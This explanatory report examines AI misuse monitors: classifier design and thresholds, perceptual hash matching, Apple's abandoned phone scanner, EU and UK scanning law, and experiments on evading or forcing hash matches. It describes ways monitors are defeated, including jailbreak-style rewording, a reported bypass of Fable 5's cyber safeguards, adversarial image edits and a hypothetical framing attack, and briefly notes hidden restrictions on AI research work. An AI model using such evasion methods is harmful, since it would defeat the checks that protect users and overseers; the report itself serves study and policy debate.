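# Can AI misuse monitors become hazards? Evidence on leaks, attacks, surveillance and the designs that limit them

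## What a misuse monitor does and how it could cause harm

A misuse monitor is an automated system, with or without human reviewers, that looks for forbidden uses of an AI service. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run monitors to stop people from using their models to develop weapons, break into computer systems, produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or plan violence. The companies also train their models to refuse such requests, but some users find ways around the refusals, so monitors provide a separate check.

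A misuse monitor creates risks of its own. Developers need examples of dangerous content to build one, and the company running it often stores what it flags, so the system holds hazardous material. The monitor also has to process everything users write to catch the few who misuse the service, and some innocent users can be reported to the police.

### One message on its way through

Suppose a nursing student asks a chatbot how nerve agents stop a person from breathing. A classifier, which is a model trained to detect content in a forbidden category, scores the message by how closely it resembles a request for help with chemical weapons. If the score is below a threshold the company chose in advance, the student gets an answer without noticing the check.

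The classifier usually reads more than the student's sentence. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its most capable public models, that its checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier chats. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

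Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for one type of harm. When a classifier's score crosses the threshold, the system can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer, or stop the answer. On the Fable models, it often passes the request to a weaker model instead. All of this can happen without human involvement.

Other flags go to a human. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for threats of violence. Trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system may detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. They can dismiss the flag or pass it on for closer investigation. If they decide that the user broke the rules, OpenAI may close the account and any others the person holds, and the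 user can appeal. When a conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

A flag can also extend how long a chat is stored. When a consumer deletes a chat, Anthropic normally removes it from storage within 30 days. But according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if the automated systems have flagged the chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

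### Matching known items and classifying new ones

Monitors use two basic techniques. Matching compares an item with a list of items already identified as forbidden. Classifying estimates whether a new item belongs to a forbidden category.

Matching is the older and simpler method, and it is used mainly against CSAM. The list contains perceptual hashes rather than the images themselves. These are short codes computed from each image so that similar-looking images get the same or close codes. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. The program shrinks a photograph, converts it to greyscale and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It calculates the average brightness of each square, then writes 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 if it is darker. These 25 digits are the hash.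 To check a new image, the program computes its hash and measures the distance to every hash on the list. If the distance to any of them is small enough, the two count as a match.

Here too, somebody has to choose the threshold for "small enough". A looser threshold catches more altered copies of a forbidden image but also produces more collisions, in which two images that look different get the same code or codes close enough to match. The method compares how images look, not what they depict. In Ofcom's example, near-identical photographs of two different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

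AI companies do use matching. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* describes how Anthropic checks images that people send to Claude through the company's own products. The system computes a perceptual hash of the image and compares it with the hash list of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects reports of child sexual abuse material. If there is a match, Anthropic sends NCMEC details of the input and the account, and notifies the user.

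But hash matching can only detect images already on the list. OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, to detect images that may be new (*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, 2025). *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same layered approach for social media and encrypted services, with hash matching as the minimum, other tools added to it, and experienced people handling borderline cases.

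Matching against a list hardly helps with most of what an AI service has to police. A chatbot writes its answers afresh, so there is no earlier copy to put on a list. A request for help with a weapon can be worded in any number of ways, in any language, and the same sentence may be innocent in one conversation and alarming in another. The company therefore needs a system that generalises from examples, and it has to accept that the results will be guesses.

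### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

The best-documented monitor of this kind is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for which content is allowed. The rules class explaining school chemistry as harmless, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful. Anthropic's blog post on the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

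Developers then have to turn the rules into thousands of training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a language model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote questions in every category, then wrote both harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translated and rephrased the results and rewrote them in the style of known attempts to get past safeguards. The researchers also added harmless queries from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations, so that the classifier would not learn to flag chemistry in general.

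The company could build this monitor without reading users' chats, but it needed a model without safeguards and a collection of harmful questions and answers, both of which it then has to keep secure. Sharma and colleagues left some details of the method out of their paper for security reasons.

The researchers trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off, so the user may see only part of it.

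In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers changed the design in two ways. A single classifier now judges the question and answer together, mainly because an answer can look innocent on its own. Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so they first run a test that needs much less.

The cheap test uses the model's own activations, the arrays of numbers that its network computes on the way to each token. A "linear probe" multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from the training examples and adds up the results. Since Claude has to compute the activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm. Only when the probe's score passes a threshold does the exchange go to the larger classifier, and the system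 then combines the two verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 5 in every 10,000, for refusal. This arrangement saves a great deal of computing, but the probe still scores every exchange, so it is not a privacy measure.

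### Two kinds of error

A false positive is harmless content that the monitor flags. A false negative is forbidden content that it misses. Lowering a given classifier's threshold makes it miss less forbidden content but flag more innocent people. For their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI models. The company thus decides how much mistaken refusal it can tolerate before it sets the threshold.

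Companies sometimes accept many false positives. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to fire on many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the company made it much wider than in any earlier launch. In biology, the monitor blocked nearly everything. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, says the company later rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in the company's tests. Better rules and training can reduce false positives without simply letting more dangerous requests through, which moving the threshold alone cannot do.

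A third measure, precision, is the share of flagged items that really are forbidden. It matters most where a flag affects a person's account or goes to the police, and it can be very low even when the error rate is tiny. *Preemptive Monitoring in E2EE Services* (2024), an Internet Society paper on scanning encrypted messages, calculates that an error rate of 0.01% across a billion messages means 100,000 extra alerts for people to check. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 of those messages are forbidden and the monitor catches 9,000 of them, it raises about 109,000 flags, of which only 8% are correct. If a million are forbidden and the same monitor again catches 90% of them, about 90% of its flags are correct. Precision depends on how common forbidden messages are, so a laboratory test with equal numbers of good and bad examples is a poor guide to how many innocent people a deployed system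 will flag.

### Four questions for the evidence

A misuse monitor could become a hazard in four ways: dangerous material could leak, errors could harm innocent people, outsiders could turn the monitor against users, and its owner or a government could widen its use. Assessing all four takes more than one kind of evidence.

Leaks could come from the training examples, the hash list, stored conversations or the classifier itself, if someone can infer from its behaviour what went into it. Researchers can test for leaks from the classifier by measuring how much a detector reveals. Such experiments cannot show whether a company secures its storage properly. Judging that requires reports of actual breaches, and an absence of reports may only mean that breaches went unnoticed or undisclosed.

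The most useful figures on monitor errors come from deployed systems, because only they reflect the real mix of users. But computing precision requires someone to check the flags, and that is usually the company itself. False negatives are even harder to measure, because there is no record of what the monitor missed. Case reports describe what a mistaken flag led to for a particular person, such as an investigation or a lost account, but they can't show how many others went through the same thing.

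An outsider might try to get an innocent person flagged, or flood the reviewers with false alarms. Laboratory tests can show that such attacks are possible against a given system under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how common they are. Whether anyone attempts one depends on motive, cost and easier alternatives. Experts can identify the danger by argument before it happens, but they can't estimate its frequency that way.

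The owner's conduct is the hardest to study, because no experiment can test what a company or a government will want in five years. It is technically easy for an owner to widen a monitor's scope by writing new rules, generating new examples and retraining it. Fable 5 already offers a small example. When it launched, Anthropic also restricted some work on developing frontier AI models, using safeguards that users could not see. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later decided to make the safeguards visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic kept the restriction, and its help page still lists a narrow set of such tasks alongside cyberattacks and biology.

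In the other case, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model and worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported behaviour, and the controls were lifted on June 30. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. The purpose was still to prevent cyberattacks, so this was not function creep, in which a system spreads from the purpose that justified it to purposes nobody agreed to. But it shows that a government can get a private company to change what its monitor blocks within three weeks.

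The main evidence on function creep itself is the history of earlier monitoring systems. That history records what actually happened, whereas predictions about AI monitors are speculative. But it involves other technologies under other laws, so how far it applies to AI monitors is debatable. Designs that limit what a monitor can reveal or retain also address this problem. A working system shows that such limits can be built, but not whether a company would keep them under pressure.

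## The experts' dispute over scanning on users' devices

The most developed argument that a monitor can be a hazard comes from a dispute about scanning on phones. Under end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot compare the pictures in it with a hash list. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Some security researchers regard this as mass surveillance. Others think that companies can do it safely and that children will suffer if nobody does.

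### Apple's proposal and its withdrawal

In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner to find known CSAM among the photos of people who used iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The scanner could have run on more than a billion devices. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each picture with a new function called NeuralHash, then compare it with a list installed on the phone. To keep any single government from controlling the list, Apple planned to include a hash only if child-protection organisations in two separate jurisdictions supplied it, such as NCMEC in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain.

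A single match would have had no consequences, because the system used cryptography to hide matches from Apple until about thirty photos had matched. It hid all matches from the phone's owner. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Apple's server would then have received low-resolution versions of the matching pictures and run a second, secret hash function on them to remove false matches. An Apple employee would have looked at the remaining pictures before the company reported anyone. Users could have avoided the scan by turning iCloud Photos off.

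Critics attacked the plan at once. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, warned that it opened a back door to surveillance and censorship around the world. Within about two weeks, outsiders recovered a version of NeuralHash that was already in the iPhone's operating system. Others produced artificial collisions within 48 hours of the code's publication. Apple postponed the launch and abandoned the plan in December 2022. The journal version of the critics' paper, *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), notes that Apple appears to have withdrawn from the most ambitious parts of the system.

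Apple gave its reasons in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted the company to detect CSAM in iCloud. Wired published the letter. In it, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's privately stored data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one type of content would invite demands to search for others. Apple, which in 2021 had promised to refuse such demands, had come to share its critics' main worry, though it also had a reputation for privacy to protect.

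### The case against scanning

*Bugs in our Pockets* concluded that no version of client-side scanning could give the police substantial benefits without undue risk to law-abiding people. Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography.

Their first argument is that neither a phone's owner nor an independent researcher can check what the scanner is looking for, because the images behind the hashes are illegal to possess. An official auditor would still have to trust the supplier's description of the images. Abelson and colleagues add that a hostile supplier could make the hash of a genuine abuse image also match a political photograph, and even someone who inspected the abuse image would not notice.

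If nobody outside can check the list, users have to rely on the people who control it. A scanner compares codes in the same way whether they come from abuse images or from pictures of a protest leader. According to the paper, "only policy decisions" keep it from looking for other images, and a software update could let it search text or video. Apple could also change the threshold of thirty matches or drop its rule about two jurisdictions. Governments could get around that rule by colluding, and the authors ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together.

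They doubt that Apple could resist government pressure. It had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store. The danger extends beyond authoritarian states. According to the paper, the EU, Australia and the United Kingdom all had laws that let them order companies to use existing scanning technology on new targets.

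A scanner on the phone is also exposed to attackers. Outsiders can only send queries to a company's server, but anyone who owns a phone can take the software apart and test an attack in private. The scanner also needs regular updates, and whoever controls the updates controls the phone. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version. Criminals or a foreign government could try the same with a scanner, or could bribe or hack the people who compile the list. Since every phone would run the same system, one failure could affect everyone.

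Antivirus programs also search a device, but they do so to protect its owner, whereas this kind of scanner looks for evidence against the owner. Abelson and colleagues therefore compare it to wiretapping the whole population without a warrant or any suspicion. The cost of searches used to limit how many people the police could watch. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, but once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person costs almost nothing.

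The authors weigh these risks against a benefit that they expect to be small. Determined offenders can alter their images to avoid a match or, if the scanner is part of an app, switch to another app. Ordinary users would stay and remain under surveillance. Only the law would then protect them, and the authors call that "a very dangerous place to be".

### Which steps are engineering and which are forecasts

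The claim that a scanner can be pointed at new targets follows from how scanners work, and the main published reply to the paper accepts that the problem is real. The exposure to attackers is also well supported, because outsiders demonstrated it on Apple's own code within weeks. It is less clear how much harm would have followed. A false match would still have had to pass the threshold, the second hash function and the human reviewer, and nobody could test all of these together because Apple never switched the system on.

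The claim that scanning would be extended to new targets, not just that it could be, is a forecast about how institutions will behave. Governments would have to ask for the new targets, the company would have to give in, and courts and parliaments would have to allow it. Apple's concessions in China and Russia are evidence that it gives in to pressure, but they concerned where it stored data and which apps it sold. Neither required it to search customers' phones for something new.

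Apple writes the iPhone's operating system, so a government able to force it to widen a scanner could presumably force it to build one. The same is true of any system whose maker can update it. In a narrow technical sense, then, the scanner adds little to what Apple can already do. But it changes the politics, because an order to add entries to a working system takes little work to carry out and is easy to keep secret, and Apple can no longer say that the capability doesn't exist. This political argument is reasonable, but no test of the software can settle it, because it depends on how ministers, judges and executives behave.

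The complaint that the scanner works against the phone's owner is a value judgement. Someone could accept every technical point in the paper and still think it fair to search all phones for a fixed set of abuse images, reasoning that people who have none lose very little. Abelson and colleagues would answer that nobody can promise the set will stay fixed, but that answer depends on their forecast of how scanning would be used.

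### The reply from British intelligence

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) was the most detailed reply. Ian Levy was technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis. They stressed that the paper was not government policy.

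Levy and Robinson complain that the debate had focused on offenders exchanging known abuse images. They distinguish seven kinds of harm, including grooming, live-streamed abuse, images that people pass around in disgust or as a joke, and teenagers who willingly send each other nude pictures. A safeguard that fails against one may work against another. They concede that offenders who trade images will probably use modified apps that don't report accurately, but a child being groomed by a stranger is very unlikely to use one.

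They propose, for example, a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone and checks messages for signs of grooming. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the phone warns the child and suggests reporting it to human moderators. The child decides whether the company sees the messages. Abelson and colleagues write that their analysis holds no matter whom the scanner notifies, but it is hard to see how this scanner acts against the phone's owner. They are still right that an attacker could study the model and that an update could make it report to someone else.

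Levy and Robinson rely on several independent checks to catch false matches before anyone refers a case to the police. These checks are a good safeguard when an attacker sends a harmless picture, because a reviewer can see that it is harmless. They don't protect the victim of a cruder attack. Abelson and colleagues point out that people already harass journalists by sending them real CSAM and then reporting them. A reviewer who opens such a file will correctly conclude that it is illegal, but may have no way to tell that the recipient never wanted it.

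Levy and Robinson think the problem of the secret list is "relatively simple to fix". Under their proposal, child-protection organisations around the world would maintain one consistent list, with cryptographic guarantees that the database holds nothing else. The organisations could vouch for the list publicly, and auditors could check it in private. This would make it much harder to secretly add an entry, but it cannot stop a parliament from openly changing what belongs on the list. It also does not work for the proposed grooming detector, which is a classifier and has no list to certify. Levy and Robinson say the legal and policy problems are probably harder than the technical ones, though they believe both can be solved.

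So the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Abelson and colleagues treat institutions as part of the threat, while Levy and Robinson treat them as repairable. Abelson and colleagues are convincing about what a scanner's design cannot guarantee, but their claim that no acceptable design exists is too strong, since the grooming warning avoids at least one of their main objections.

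### What detection contributes

The case for scanning is that investigators would lose leads without it. NCMEC received 29.4 million reports in 2021, but Levy and Robinson warn that this number is easy to misread, partly because many reports seem to come from images that went viral. That year Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC. Some were incomplete, and others did not concern child abuse. The agency sent 20,038 of them, about one in five, to local police forces. Over the same period, more than 6,500 people in the UK were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily for child-abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children.

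Scanning should not be credited with all those arrests. Levy and Robinson say that the data to connect individual reports with convictions do not exist, since a report may open a new case or add to an old one. Some companies propose to look for suspicious patterns of account behaviour instead of accessing messages. Levy and Robinson argue that content matters because, in most of the seven kinds of harm, a tip based only on behaviour would be a computer's unexplained suspicion, and police could hardly get authority to arrest or watch somebody on that basis.

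Child-protection groups make a similar case. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, cites the IWF's statement from November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and respectful of privacy. The digest also quotes a coalition of child-rights advocates that wants companies to be allowed to search for every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern when an EU law permitting such detection was about to lapse in March 2026. These organisations handle the reports and know their value at first hand. But most detection today happens on companies' servers, in content the companies can read, so its record is only indirect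 evidence of what scanners on phones would achieve.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 that protection has covered messaging apps and webmail. Companies that wanted to keep scanning for CSAM therefore needed an exemption. The EU passed a temporary one in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. Talks on another extension broke down on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail with legal vacuum expected* reported, so the exemption lapsed.

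A new exemption followed in July and runs until 3 April 2028. It allows companies to scan but does not oblige them to. Before the regulation passed, the European Parliament added a clause that excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The preamble to the regulation, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), calls even voluntary scanning an interference with the rights of all users. The regulation calls for the least intrusive technology, annual reports that include false positive rates, and the deletion of data within 12 months of a suspected case.

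The permanent law is still in dispute more than four years after the European Commission proposed it. The original plan would have covered encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the explicit duty to scan, according to an article quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament prefers compulsory searches of particular suspects, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover new images and grooming as well as known images.

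In June, the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encryption out of the law. A leak on 1 December showed that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, had proposed removing the express protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the German Bar Association warned this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in the post *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December.

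In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require a service to use approved technology to find CSAM, even in private messages. The Act makes no exception for encrypted services, which might have to scan on users' devices to comply. Ministers said in September 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible.

This history supports part of the forecast in *Bugs in our Pockets*. Governments have pressed for wider scanning, and within months the July exclusion of encrypted messages became a bargaining chip. But the expansion EU governments are now discussing is limited to child sexual abuse, far from the search for dissidents that the paper warned of. So far, the objectors have also kept encrypted messages out of the law.

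### How far the argument applies to AI services

A chatbot company's servers usually have to read a user's messages to answer them. A monitor on those servers does not break encryption, so the main objection to scanning on phones does not apply.

The sense of intrusion may remain. Abelson and colleagues considered services such as online backups, which belong to the user but sit on a company's machines. They would treat such a service like the user's own device if it is meant to be a private space. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and many surely think of those conversations as private. But companies publish rules of use that customers accept when they sign up, and Abelson and colleagues cite this as one reason scanning usually happens on servers.

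A monitor on a server is harder to attack because attackers cannot take it apart. The company can also watch for suspicious series of queries, which Abelson and colleagues call the only real known defence against someone copying a model or extracting its training data. But honest researchers cannot inspect the monitor either. They found the weaknesses of NeuralHash within weeks because Apple had put the code on people's phones. Outsiders can test how a classifier on a company's server responds, but they must rely on the company's account of what else it records.

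An AI company's rules are also harder to check than Apple's list. That list was secret, but independent child-protection organisations would have supplied it, and Apple could not have chosen the entries alone under its own policy. An AI company controls its classifiers' rules, examples and thresholds itself. It has no list for an outside body to certify, so Levy and Robinson's proposed remedy is of little use. The company has a legitimate reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing detailed rules would help people get around them. Abelson and colleagues saw the same conflict between secrecy and accountability in phone scanning, and concluded that a system that has to hide its targets cannot be fully accountable for them.

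A text classifier's scope is also easier to change. A speed camera, one of the paper's examples of a well-limited monitor, detects speeding at one spot and can do little else. Apple's scanner could have searched for any image, but someone would have needed a copy of it first. A text classifier needs only a description of what to look for, and users may not see when that description changes, as with Anthropic's restriction on AI research. Categories of text also have unclear boundaries. Europol searches messages with a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and Abelson and colleagues expect that such a list, if used on everyone's phone, would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A modern classifier uses context and should make fewer of these mistakes, but someone still has to decide how to tell a thriller from a real plan for a crime.

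The objection that scanning software works against the device's owner is weaker for AI misuse monitors, because the company owns the model and is entitled to refuse to help with a nerve agent, much as a chemist may refuse a sale. A monitor that only blocks an answer doesn't search the user's belongings, and it leaves the user no worse off than before they asked. It becomes more like a phone scanner when the company stores the conversation, studies the user's other chats or tells the police.

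The comparison therefore matters most for reporting. Apple's plan relied on a list of known images, a threshold number of matches and a human reviewer, and American law already requires companies to report CSAM that they find. OpenAI also has human reviewers for threats of violence, but it has no list or count of matches, and it decides for itself what level of risk justifies calling the police. The EU's temporary regulation offers little guidance because it covers services that people use to communicate with each other, and a chat between one person and a model appears to fall outside it. The regulation limits storage of data from suspected cases to 12 months, and Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for twice that long.

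## Experiments on false matches and missed images

Outsiders have tested hash matching more than any other part of a misuse monitor, because they can get the software. Apple built NeuralHash into its operating systems. Facebook published its own hash function, PDQ, in 2019. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA, which it developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, but a working copy leaked. PhotoDNA matters most of the three, since NCMEC, Microsoft and hundreds of other companies use it to look for CSAM.

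Most of the experiments assume a skilled attacker who alters images. One large study instead counts how often the functions confuse ordinary photographs.

### Evading a match

To share a known abuse image undetected, an offender needs a copy that looks the same to people but gets a sufficiently different code. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested how often an attacker could produce one. They used harmless photographs from ImageNet, a public research collection, and five hash functions, including PDQ but not NeuralHash or PhotoDNA. They made a mock list of 100,000 images, tried to get altered copies of 1,000 of them past it, and repeated this ten times with fresh lists. More than 99.9% of the copies escaped detection while still showing the same picture.

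The obvious defence against altered copies is a looser matching threshold, but that also flags more harmless images. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. PDQ would wrongly flag about a million images a day at the strictest of three thresholds and about 1.6 billion, more than a third of all images shared, at the loosest. Longer lists also produce more false matches, because they contain more images that a harmless photo can resemble. When the researchers lengthened the list to 500,000 images, PDQ's false positive rate at the strictest threshold rose from roughly 0.02% to 0.11%.

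Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested attacks on a copy of NeuralHash taken from a Mac. In their main evasion test, they altered 10,000 images in ways people could hardly see and changed the code of every one. They counted a single changed digit as success, which would be enough to evade a system that requires identical codes but not one that also accepts close ones. In a further run, they changed more than half of the digits in every image's code. Ordinary photo editing also changed many codes, so an offender would not always need technical skill.

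*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all resisted evasion well, contrary to earlier studies. The attacker's access probably explains part of the difference. The 2024 attack could only query the functions, whereas Struppek and colleagues could examine NeuralHash's network itself. Access doesn't explain the conflicting results for PDQ, because Jain and colleagues also attacked it only through queries. Success rates also depend on how many attempts and how much visible damage to the image the experimenter allows. A figure like 99.9% applies to a patient attacker who has the software rather than to a typical offender.

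PhotoDNA's secrecy now offers less protection than it did. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images, and identified several weaknesses in the design. CyberInsider reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks affect the version now in use.

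*Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a way to harden existing hash functions against evasion without retraining them. The method does not repair existing collisions, and with some functions it visibly changes the image's texture.

### Forcing a match

Evasion makes a monitor less useful, but forced matches can harm innocent people. In a forced match, the attacker alters a harmless picture so that its code matches one on the list.

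Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the forbidden images. They then tried to alter 10,000 other pictures so that each had exactly the same code as one of the dog photographs, and succeeded with about 90% of them. Most of the altered pictures contained patches of colour, which were often hardly noticeable.

Prokos, Fendley and colleagues tried the same with PhotoDNA and PDQ in *Squint Hard Enough* (2023). Microsoft does not disclose PhotoDNA's matching threshold, so the researchers picked thresholds that gave no false matches among 157 ordinary photographs. They then took 30 random pairs of images and tried to alter the first image in each pair to match the second. They succeeded with 17 pairs for PhotoDNA and all 30 for PDQ. When they later compared several versions of the attack, the best succeeded 90% of the time on PhotoDNA. Forcing a very close match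 on PDQ left obvious noise in the picture.

Suppose someone wants to get a colleague into trouble and sends him a funny picture of a cat whose code matches that of a child sexual abuse image. The colleague sees only a cat and saves it. His phone uploads the picture, and the monitor records a match. The attacker needs a code that is on the monitor's list, and the organisations that compile such lists keep them secret. But *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, argues that we should expect at least some of the codes to leak.

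Abelson and colleagues had warned that an attacker could alter an abuse image to match a political photograph and have it added to the list. The experiments on PhotoDNA and PDQ show that making the images match is feasible with functions that companies use today, though the attacker would still have to get the altered image accepted and past any later checks.

### Would Apple's other checks have caught it?

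When outsiders published the first NeuralHash collision in August 2021, Apple replied that the outsiders had examined a generic version, not the final one. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a co-author of *Squint Hard Enough*, expected the final system to have collisions too, unless Apple changed the function first. MacRumors reported both responses in *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*.

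Apple answered more convincingly that its second, secret hash and its human reviewers would catch such a picture. According to Apple's (2021) review of the system's security, an employee who saw that a picture was harmless would neither close the account nor file a report. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, concluded that attackers could only "annoy Apple's response team" until the team learned to filter out the fakes.

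The second hash only helps if its mistakes are independent of NeuralHash's. If the two functions work alike, a picture that fools one may fool the other, and Educated Guesswork called on Apple to publish figures on how often their mistakes overlap. In an informal but encouraging test, Brad Dwyer of the computer vision company Roboflow ran the published pair of colliding images through CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates pictures to text, and its output made them easy to tell apart. But he tested only one pair, and its maker had not been trying to fool CLIP.

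Struppek and colleagues accept that a secret check on the server would make forced matches less effective. But the company must then be able to see the pictures, which weakens the privacy that scanning on the phone was supposed to preserve.

Human review is the strongest protection against a false report. Apple's reviewers would have judged whether a picture was CSAM, not whether it matched the list, so they would not have reported a political photograph on the list unless somebody also coerced them. Prokos and colleagues still think review is not enough, because in an encrypted service the harm begins when a stranger opens a private picture. A reviewer may also be working for someone else. In 2019, prosecutors charged Twitter employees with spying on critics of Saudi Arabia. A chatbot company also faces the risk of disloyal staff, although the point about encryption does not apply to it.

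### Collisions that nobody arranged

False matches can also happen by accident. For *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces from the public CelebA collection and compared all the codes with each other. They altered no image to force a match. They chose faces because faces are common in CSAM and on phones. For comparison, they hashed an equally large set of images without people.

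NeuralHash gave no false collisions among the images without people and 12 among the faces. It also missed most of the matches it should have made. The researchers had identified at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates among the faces, and NeuralHash failed to match 64.7% of them. (The counts printed in the same table would give 66%, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

The 12 collisions are surprising because a NeuralHash code has 96 bits. If images were spread evenly over all possible codes, someone would have to hash about 280 trillion before two different ones shared a code by chance. With faces, the first false collision came after about 70,000 images.

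This happens because faces look alike, so their codes crowd together. For the images without people, each bit was 1 roughly half the time, as it should be. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits leaned clearly towards 0 or 1. Many bits were also correlated, so knowing one helped to predict another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested blurring because abusers often blur faces to hide who they are. Heavy blurring made the crowding worse, raising the number of false collisions from 12 to 270.

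PhotoDNA uses a much longer code, of 1,152 bits. It gives similar images close codes rather than identical ones, so whether two images count as a match depends on the threshold, the maximum distance allowed between their codes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested thresholds of 150 and 175 because an earlier analysis had recommended that range. According to that analysis, PhotoDNA produced no false matches below a distance of 200 and would detect more than 99% of true matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found their first false match at a distance of 144.

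| Result on 202,599 face images | NeuralHash, identical codes | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False collisions | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Near-duplicates missed | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Length of an ideal code with as many collisions | 30.7 bits | 34.2 bits | 29.2 bits |
| Estimated share of images in a false match, among 1 million | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.16% |
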